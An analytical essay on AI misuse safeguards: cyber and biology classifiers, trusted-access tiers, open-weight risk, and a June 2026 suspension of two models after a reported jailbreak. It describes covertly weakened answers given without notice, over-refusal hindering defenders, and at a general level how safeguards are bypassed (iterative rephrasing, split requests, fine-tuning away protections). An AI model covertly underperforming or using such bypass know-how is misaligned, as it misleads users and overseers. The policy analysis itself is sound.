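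Fable 5.1 runs a lightweight check of the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged requests and helps decide which to block. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Its classifiers also reached the top score on a set of harmful examples. One outside firm spent about 74 hours trying to defeat the cyber safeguards and did not obtain a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. This is much better evidence about missed attacks than Anthropic has published for the August biology change, although criminals can spend far more than 74 hours.

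The newest version, Fable 5.2, still has substantial restrictions. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity. A large fraction of dual-use biology questions still fall back to another model, and the company does not recommend any Fable model for professional biology research. It says false-positive rates are lowest in biology, AI development and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). That leaves cybersecurity as the main area for wrongful blocks, at least by Anthropic's definition.

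The same page shows why $10 may be too low an estimate for *B*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger a block. After a fallback in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests it blocks before giving any answer in the three areas with the lowest error rates, so an honest user whose request is wrongly blocked this way still pays for it.

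### Hidden limits and the price of visibility

Fable 5 originally had another restriction, disclosed in a paragraph of its 319-page system card, that weakened its help with building leading AI models. Users got no notice when the restriction took effect, so they could receive a deliberately poor answer without knowing it, as *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes.

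In the current version of the system card, Anthropic says it feared speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. The requests were mostly for ordinary engineering, so the danger was much less direct than that of a cyberattack. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to withhold this help, even if the motive is partly competitive, but he calls the original policy a serious mistake.

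Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Mowshowitz). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, so the true share was likely lower, but it would still have been far above 0.03%.

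Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the restriction. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

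Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. It promised to send such requests visibly to Opus 4.8, as it already did for biology and cybersecurity. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It added that an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives.

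An attacker who sees that a request was blocked can keep changing it until a version gets through. To resist this, the classifier has to block many harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. With a hidden limit, the attacker learns much less, and those harmless requests can be left alone.

A safeguard's mistake does more damage when it is hidden from the user. Someone who sees a block can rephrase the question or use another tool, but someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend days building on it. They also can't report the error, so the company loses evidence it could use to improve the classifier. Suppose a hidden limit wrongly affects 100 requests per million and a visible one affects 1,000. The hidden limit is better for honest users only if each of its mistakes does less than ten times as much harm, and a researcher who trusts a weakened answer could easily be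 harmed more than that. The hidden limit would also give every other user a reason to doubt the answers they get, even though it never affects their work.

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives. But by September, AI development was among the three areas with the lowest false-positive rates. Making the safeguard visible therefore seems to have caused fewer false positives than the company feared, although it has not published a comparison with the hidden version. Willison welcomed the change but would prefer Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

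### Judging the content of a request

A safeguard that blocks a whole topic will block its harmless parts too, while one that relies on the user's stated purpose can be fooled by attackers who lie. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much stated purpose can matter. The researchers, most of them at the AI security company Irregular, asked three leading models to collect files containing passwords from a company's cloud storage and erase the access records. They gave each model the same request with two different introductions. All three refused with one introduction and complied with the other.

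They propose judging a request by its technical content, using five properties.

| Property | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Almost none to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Layperson to expert |
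| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask | Almost never to routinely |

A model that checks a private program for common flaws contributes little to an attack. It contributes much more if it writes code to exploit those flaws, and it carries out most of the attack if it also finds targets and runs the code against them. All three requests concern software flaws, so a ban on the topic would block them all. A policy based on how much each request contributes to an attack could allow the check and refuse the other two.

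The properties also separate requests that older classifications group together. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making software start automatically, one on Windows computers and one on a type of network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category. But Windows administrators do this routinely, and antivirus software would probably detect any abuse, while the network version is rarer among honest users, harder to do and harder to detect.

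A company still has to decide which combinations to allow, based on its risk tolerance. The strictest example in the paper permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that this policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. Applied to everything, it would also block requests to convert image files, because they have no defensive benefit, so a company would first have to pick out the requests that concern security.

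Offensive risk, contribution and complexity together give a rough estimate of *L*, and defensive benefit and frequency give a rough estimate of *B*. None of these factors estimates *p*, the chance that the person asking is an attacker. Linder and colleagues deliberately leave out intent because a single request rarely reveals it, and they treat rarity among honest users as only a weak warning sign. They suggest adding an estimate of how often attackers make each kind of request. That would be a major improvement, because a dangerous request that defenders make 10,000 times as often as attackers deserves a different answer from one that both make equally often.

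Their method also relies on experts to rate each request by hand, and the experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much experience a task required. An automated version would need many rated examples, and some of its ratings would be wrong. Judging requests one at a time also misses attackers who divide a project into parts that each look harmless, as attackers did in a 2025 espionage campaign. Linder and colleagues therefore want companies to combine the method with monitoring across requests.

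Even with those limits, it is a better starting point than a list of banned topics, because a company using it must state what benefit is lost by refusing a request. Anthropic's distinction between source code and compiled programs follows similar reasoning.

### The defenders' complaint

A refusal can cost a security team far more than $10 during an attack. If a hospital loses $50,000 an hour while its systems are down and a refusal delays the repair by two hours, *B* is $100,000. With *L* at $1 million, the company should block the request only if the chance of harm is above about 9%, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a user who loses $10. The classifier usually can't reliably tell these users apart.

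*The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that refusals of legitimate requests hinder defenders but not attackers. If a model refuses to untangle disguised malware or explain a working attack because the request looks harmful, the analyst has to do the work by hand. Attackers can use an open-weight model with few restrictions, or remove the restrictions from one that has them.

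The main example of over-blocking is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's usual hosted model refused to help with the forensic work, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. Most organisations would have found the switch harder, because running open-weight models is part of Hugging Face's business. The incident shows that over-blocking can hurt defenders when speed matters most, but it is one case, and Cisco Talos gives no figures for how often models refuse such requests.

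A partial reply is that companies do not intend to block this work. Anthropic lists incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works as benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, and Fable 5.1 interferes with defensive work less than Fable 5 did. If these refusals are errors, the remedy is a more accurate classifier, not the removal of restrictions on building malware. But Anthropic also says that its safety margin will catch some benign requests. It chose to accept those errors, which hinder a hospital under attack as much as deliberate refusals would.

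A stronger reply, based on marginal risk, is that removing a leading hosted model's safeguards would give attackers a new capability if the model can find flaws that no open-weight model can. Cisco Talos answers that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. To the extent that this is true, defenders lose less by switching to them, though many still lack the staff and hardware to run one.

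Cisco Talos wants each organisation to control its own safeguards, rather than use models without any. It suggests that a security team could run a model on its own computers, rent computers to run a model of its choice, or share one with other firms in its industry. The team could also keep using a leading hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted one. This last option looks the most practical for many teams, since it needs little investment at first and does not require the hosted model's provider to loosen its safeguards for everyone. However, the backup model may interpret a request differently, and somebody has to maintain it.

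Cisco Talos also recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse. Teams could do this before an emergency by replaying requests from past incidents and recording the refusals and how long each one delayed the work. Model providers could use the same results to estimate *B* for defenders, and to decide whether faster checks on who is asking, such as the verified-user programmes that some already run, would help more than changing the classifier again.

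## Who should get the full tool, and in what form?

A provider that knows who its users are can help a bank's own testers attack a program and refuse the same request from a thief, which a content filter cannot do.

Under the earlier rule for blocking, verifying users changes both the chance that a request is harmful and the cost of refusing an honest one. Suppose that answering a harmful request of this kind causes an average loss of $100,000, and refusing an honest user wastes $10 of their time. The provider should then refuse if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 of the unverified people who ask are criminals, it should refuse all unverified users. Among verified professional testers, the share might be 1 in 50,000, so it should answer them. A refusal also costs a professional more. If it costs them $500 of work, the threshold for refusing rises to about 1 in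 200.

### How the cyber programmes work

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
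| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applying for the lowest tier shows a government photo ID, describes their security work and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can still qualify if it has been in business for a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can document recent client work. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices. An attestation is weaker than an inspection because the firm vouches for itself. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

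Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier, and leaves its biology safeguards in place. By default, it also keeps records of what approved users do so it can look for misuse. Approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Even then, a security firm's clients can receive a finished report but cannot send requests to the model.

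OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves its trained refusals. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered a set of advanced requests, such as how to get past a login.

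| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For the most dangerous work, removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. OpenAI ran this test itself, and the test measured whether the model would answer, not how good its answers were.

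OpenAI also takes the model's capability into account when setting what each tier allows. As of November, Blue access reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI requires Red approval to reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender with Blue access therefore has to choose between the newest model with ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses less. This is sensible when OpenAI has only limited trust in a user, since misjudging that user does more damage when the model is stronger.

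### Biology is further behind

Anthropic's equivalent programme for biologists is much smaller. The company's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan, developed with the US government, to give life scientists the Mythos models, which are more capable than the Opus models that other biologists and chemists must use. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invite-only.

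OpenAI accepts applications only from organisations. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the applicant describes its research and may use the models only for the purposes OpenAI approves. It must have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person who oversees the programme. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If a breach of the terms harms somebody else, the organisation must cover OpenAI's legal liability. GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for drug discovery and other life-science research, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

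Vetted users in biology also face limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes giving selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics while blocking anything associated with making weapons.

Relying on institutions makes more sense in biology than in security. Most professional biologists work in laboratories, which a university can supervise, while much security work comes from volunteers and independent researchers. A single harmful answer may also cause far more damage in biology, which justifies slower checks. But a biologist at a small start-up, or at a university that can't meet the conditions, has to use a weaker model.

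### A head start for defenders

A company can also give some users a model earlier than others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access and contrasted this with OpenAI's effort to make its cyber tools more widely available to verified defenders.

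*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone who installed the updates benefited, although hardly any of them had access to the model.

In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to 150 more organisations. VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that the company expected models with similar hacking abilities to become more common within six to twelve months, and regarded reliable safeguards against misuse as an unsolved problem for the whole industry. In October Anthropic offered a newer version, Mythos 5.1, in all three tiers of its verification programme, and moved Glasswing members into the top tier without making them reapply. In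 six months, access to this class of model had widened from about 40 organisations to any approved individual researcher.

### A model of the head start

Landolt and colleagues treat the decision as a game with three players. An AI company moves first by releasing a new model to everyone at once, giving it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, or withholding it from both sides. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws, in rounds that each represent a week.

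The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Each step except shipping, which always takes one week, has a fixed chance of success per week. This chance depends on which model the player has. A step with a chance of *κ* takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so an attacker with Mythos Preview, who has a 31% chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of building the attack, needs

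1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The same calculation, using the rates that Landolt and colleagues estimated, gives the other averages for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview (the others use Opus 4.6) | Attacker ready after | Defender ships a patch after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | defender 1.5 weeks behind |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | defender 3.1 weeks behind |
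| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | defender 1.5 weeks ahead |

Giving both sides the new model speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half weeks. The head start is the only one of the three options in which the defender finishes first on average. It still doesn't prevent all the damage, because users take about nine weeks to install a patch.

The paper's main result is that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities and very little on how capable the models are. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off. For the release of Mythos Preview, with two flaws to compete over, the company's best choice was to give the defender a 24-week head start, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release did. Landolt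 and colleagues also simulated four successive releases repeatedly, varying their estimates of the models' abilities, and some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the simulations.

Four assumptions carry this result.

1. *The attacker stays one model behind for the whole head start.* Nobody steals the new model, and no rival releases an equally good one. If Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months was right, 168 days only just fits.
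2. *There is one defender, and it has the new model.* In April most of the world's defenders did not.
3. *The estimated abilities are roughly right.* They come from five simulated experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who read test results and guessed the weekly chances. All five were the same model, GPT-5.1, in different roles. They could easily share a mistake, and the simulations varied the estimates only by about as much as the five disagreed.
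4. *Delay costs the company a moderate amount.* No public data exist on this cost, so the researchers picked a value from the range in which a limited head start is worthwhile. For Mythos Preview, a head start remained the best choice at every cost they examined, but its best length changed.

I trust the direction of the result much more than the figure of 168 days, or 24 weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. The direction depends mainly on defenders having more steps to complete than attackers, which is true of most organisations today. It could change if AI agents learn to test and install patches with little human help. Giving everybody the same model might then favour the defender.

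The model also leaves out everyone who wants the tool for something other than security, except as part of the company's cost of delay. A doctor or a novelist who waits 24 weeks gains little beyond safer software.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, Eadicicco reported on November 30, 2026. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei could extend it if he is dissatisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier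 model to address security*.

The release pause keeps the strongest new models away from unknown users. The training delay also gives Anthropic time to protect a future model from theft and to address harm the model might cause without a malicious user.

A pause on *general* release still allows trusted access. If Anthropic gives verified defenders new models during the pause, they will get a head start much like the one in the game, except that it will end when the filters are good enough rather than after a set number of weeks. This seems a better rule for ending it, because the danger of a general release depends on what the filters miss. But the company decides what counts as good enough. A published target for missed attacks and wrongful blocks would make it harder for the company to end the pause early in response to a better release from a competitor.

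The pause disadvantages people who would never misuse the model, and it does little to stop an attacker who can use a rival's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the pause to cost Anthropic much. Amodei calls halting AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

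### Who chooses, who waits and who gets in

Trusted access lets private companies decide who gets the best protection. When Anthropic assesses an applicant, it considers the laws of the country where the applicant works and whether somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the same company decides the new application. At OpenAI, support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

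The companies can argue that somebody has to choose, and that a government would probably take longer and might favour its political allies. They can also point to the US government's role in Anthropic's top tier. But that role will not reassure a European power company, which now needs approval from an American firm working with American officials to test its own grid with the best tools. I think the companies should publish how many applicants they reject, by country and size, and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. They could do both without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

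A second objection is that small organisations and poorer countries wait longest for the full tool. Daybreak is not available in every region. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and a small testing firm needs certified staff. A hospital with one overworked technician is unlikely to apply.

Such a hospital gets some protection anyway. It can install the Firefox updates that came out of Mozilla's early access, and anyone can use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code and repair known flaws. Individuals can also apply for Defense Access and may hear back within two days. But such updates do not cover software written specially for the hospital, and they help only if the hospital installs them promptly. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, which the game includes as a second way to build an attack. An organisation that is slow to update could therefore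 end up worse off because better-connected defenders found the flaw first. Early access would do more good if companies also helped organisations that struggle to install updates.

Finally, attackers can steal or borrow an approved account. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of having an account stolen. A firm with 75 users then has about a 7% chance of at least one theft a year, and 100 such firms would together lose an average of seven or eight accounts a year. A provider has to plan for some thefts because it can't expect to prevent them all.

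Both companies limit how useful a stolen login would be. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical key because it is harder to copy than a password, and it restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved network addresses. Anthropic requires firms to replace their software's keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing such keys in Defense Access from December 15. Monitoring may catch an account whose activity suddenly changes, but it is weaker for organisations that can use the programme without Anthropic keeping their records.

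Verification can also fail when nothing has been stolen. OpenAI had to remove access from some Blue accounts after discovering a technical fault in its checks. Identity checks also can't detect intentions, so a qualified employee with a grudge will pass.

These failures are a good reason to keep blocking the most dangerous help in every tier, but a weaker reason to abolish the tiers. A few stolen accounts that the provider can close are less dangerous than giving everyone the access those accounts have, and refusing everyone would leave honest defenders without the tool.

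### Why open weights need a different standard

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a mistake in an open-weight model can do harm for much longer. Suppose a model helps fraudsters steal an extra $10 million a month. If its provider hosts it and fixes the problem after two months, the loss is $20 million. If fraudsters keep using downloaded copies for three years, the loss is $360 million. Because the same mistake can lead to a loss 18 times as large, the developer needs to be more confident that a model is safe before releasing its weights.

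The developer also cannot count on the safeguards it trained into the model. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, built TamperBench, a tool that simulates a range of attacks on a model's safeguards in a standard way, and used it to compare 21 popular open-weight language models. The researchers were able to modify all 21 to get around the safety protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

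A result of 21 out of 21 is strong evidence that the weakness is general and not the fault of a few careless developers. It doesn't show how much harm the modified models could do, since a model that can provide little accurate information about viruses is of little use to a bioterrorist even without its refusals.

Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what a skilled group could make it do after altering it. Tse and colleagues recommend this and also conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A hosted model that could help an attacker may be safe enough behind filters and identity checks, but it would lose those protections once people could download it.

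### What openness gives

A downloaded model cannot be recalled, which makes mistakes more costly but also protects users. A clinic that builds its records system on one can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or changes its policy. No company or government can switch it off from abroad. If the clinic and others like it gain $15 million a month from a model they could not otherwise have used, they gain $540 million over three years, which is more than the fraud in the earlier example costs.

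Open weights also answer the objections to trusted access better than any reform of it could. Nobody has to apply for access, and no AI company decides whose work is respectable. A security team in a country that Daybreak does not serve can run the model on its own computers. Researchers can adapt the model to a language with too few speakers to interest a large firm. Hospitals can use it without sending patient records elsewhere, and it can run where the internet connection is poor.

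Open weights also help safety research, because some studies of how a model reaches its answers require access to its weights, which a developer interface does not give. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and look for biases or flaws that the developer missed. The Waterloo study depended on open weights, which let the researchers test those 21 models without any company's permission. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of its leaders, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" and notes that hosted models may have similar weaknesses.

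Open weights spread power. If only three or four companies control the best models, they also control much of what other people can build, study and defend. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which concludes that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the additional risk.

Irreversibility therefore raises the stakes on both sides and does not settle the question alone. It favours waiting when the evidence is poor and likely to improve soon, because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. However, each month of waiting also harms the clinic.

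### Testing according to distance from the frontier

In November 2026 Tse and colleagues proposed that the amount of safety work a developer does on an open-weight model should depend on how the model compares with the most capable hosted models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in how strict the rules are.

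| Open-weight model compared with the best hosted ones | Safety work |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| About equal | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simpler tests and self-governance by developers and the community |

The scale is based on marginal risk. A model well below the frontier probably adds little to what attackers can already do, so a university that publishes a small one should not need an expensive audit. The scale also places the heaviest requirements on the developers most able to meet them.

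If open-weight models trail the frontier by up to a year, one that matched Mythos Preview could appear in the spring of 2027. The frontier will have moved by then, so that model could count as well below it, even though Anthropic considered the same abilities too dangerous for general release in 2026. Defenders will have had a year to repair their software, but many will not have done so, and a hosted model with the same abilities would still have safeguards that users could remove from the downloaded one.

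The framework partly addresses this by setting fixed "red lines" for biology, hacking and other dangers. Developers must suspend any release that crosses one, however far the model is behind the frontier. The framework also has them review whether small increases in risk have added up over successive releases. But a developer that runs only simplified tests may not notice that its model has crossed a red line. I would let developers do less testing in most areas the further their model is behind the frontier, but still require a full worst-case test in biology and hacking for any model whose simplified test results come close to a red line.

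Models in the middle, whose risk is tolerable only with precautions, can be released in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. More users then got access, including through the developer interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The early stages gave defenders a head start similar to Glasswing's and gave Z.AI a last chance to find a serious problem while it could still withdraw the model.

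## When does a broken safeguard justify withdrawing a tool?

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off within hours. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do this with its two newest models, after a report that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards with prompts.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2 President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. Its provisions included a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software flaws. Anthropic had spent weeks discussing the government's approach with officials. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, but only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5.

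Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. The department relied on export controls rather than the new executive order. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country can count as a "deemed export", so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users'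 nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

Two weeks later, on June 26, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

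The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but only for users the government knew. This is consistent with trusted access and suggests that officials were mainly worried about who could access the underlying model.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argues mainly that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws. These models included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

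If that is right, what the Amazon researchers obtained added almost no risk. A criminal could have gotten the same help from any of the other models, both before and after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its account changed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a few minor flaws that were already publicly known and did not mention exploit code. Anthropic acknowledged the code on June 30. It may have learned more in between, since it said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic also called the behaviour a "borderline case" for its safeguards. That seems generous for the exploit, because Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes writing exploits.

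The comparison with weaker models is also limited because it covers only what the researchers got out of Fable 5, and the same technique might have obtained more. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities of that kind, but it gives no figures from such a test.

### The government's reasons

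The government has explained very little. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department had still not explained the controls. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports only that the department lifted them after reviewing national security concerns.

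RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, gives the fullest account of the White House's reasons. It says the Amazon report reportedly described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China's access to the model. Anthropic describes a narrow bypass of Fable 5. The difference matters because a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards, unlike a narrow bypass, would give any user something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer to the public.

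The worry about China is reasonable if the jailbreak was broad, but weak if it was narrow, since a Chinese model could already produce the same exploit.

The warning is somewhat more credible because it came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and rents computers to it, and so stood to lose money from a shutdown. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, and reporting a flaw is not the same as asking for a worldwide suspension. Zafar notes that the Pentagon had already flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That makes a political motive harder to rule out, although nothing public establishes one.

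Outside experts mostly criticised the order. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that dozens of security specialists and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks the administration wanted to block Americans as well and used export controls because they were the available legal tool. He argues that America's security suffers if its allies' banks and power grids cannot use the best tools to find flaws in their systems. These experts know defenders' work well, but they had probably not seen the government's evidence.

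The most relevant technical opinion came from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If Anthropic's account is fair, one part of the department found little wrong with safeguards that another part had treated as a security threat.

### What the suspension cost and what it bought

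Most users lost fairly little from the recall of Fable 5, although Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been out for three days, and the company's other models stayed available. A programmer could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had probably been using the week before.

Defenders lost more. Stokel-Walker gives the examples of Mozilla's repairs to Firefox and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos on its own live code. The model could combine several minor flaws into a serious one and write code to check whether an attack would work. But both companies used the earlier Mythos Preview, which the order does not seem to have covered. Defenders therefore lost the improvement from one version to the next, for two weeks for the first American organisations and longer for foreign ones. On June 30, Anthropic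 was still negotiating access for its international partners.

Some harm outlasted the suspension. Foreign hospitals and banks now know that the US government can switch off an American model on a Friday evening, which gives them a reason to choose a less capable or Chinese one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

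On June 12, however, officials could not yet be sure how many kinds of attack the technique would enable, whether anybody hostile had found it, or how quickly Anthropic could block it. The underlying model was better at hacking than any other available, and an attack could have happened while officials waited to find out.

A simple rule shows how long such ignorance can justify a suspension. Let *q* be the chance that the jailbreak is grave, *H* the expected damage per day if it is and the tool stays online, and *C* the daily cost of taking the tool away. Suspension is worthwhile while

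*q × H > C*

Suppose that *H* is $1 billion and *C* is $20 million, so the break-even chance is 2%. On the first evening, officials put *q* at 5%. They are right to suspend the tool, because keeping it online would cause an expected $50 million of damage a day, while suspending it costs $20 million. Three days of tests then show that the technique yields only what weaker models already offer, so *q* falls to 0.2% and the expected damage to $2 million a day. An 18-day suspension would save an expected net $90 million in its first three days and lose $270 million over the other 15.

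These figures are invented, but the pattern probably fits the June case. A short emergency pause was defensible given what the government knew. The case for extending it into the later weeks depends on evidence the government has not published. Anthropic began the comparison with weaker models within hours, and government testers could have repeated it over a weekend.

A narrower order would also have reduced *C*. The danger was hacking, and Anthropic could already send hacking requests to Opus 4.8. An order to send all of them there would have left Fable 5 available to translators, doctors and novelists. Export controls restrict access by nationality, which was a poor match for the problem.

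### The fix

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

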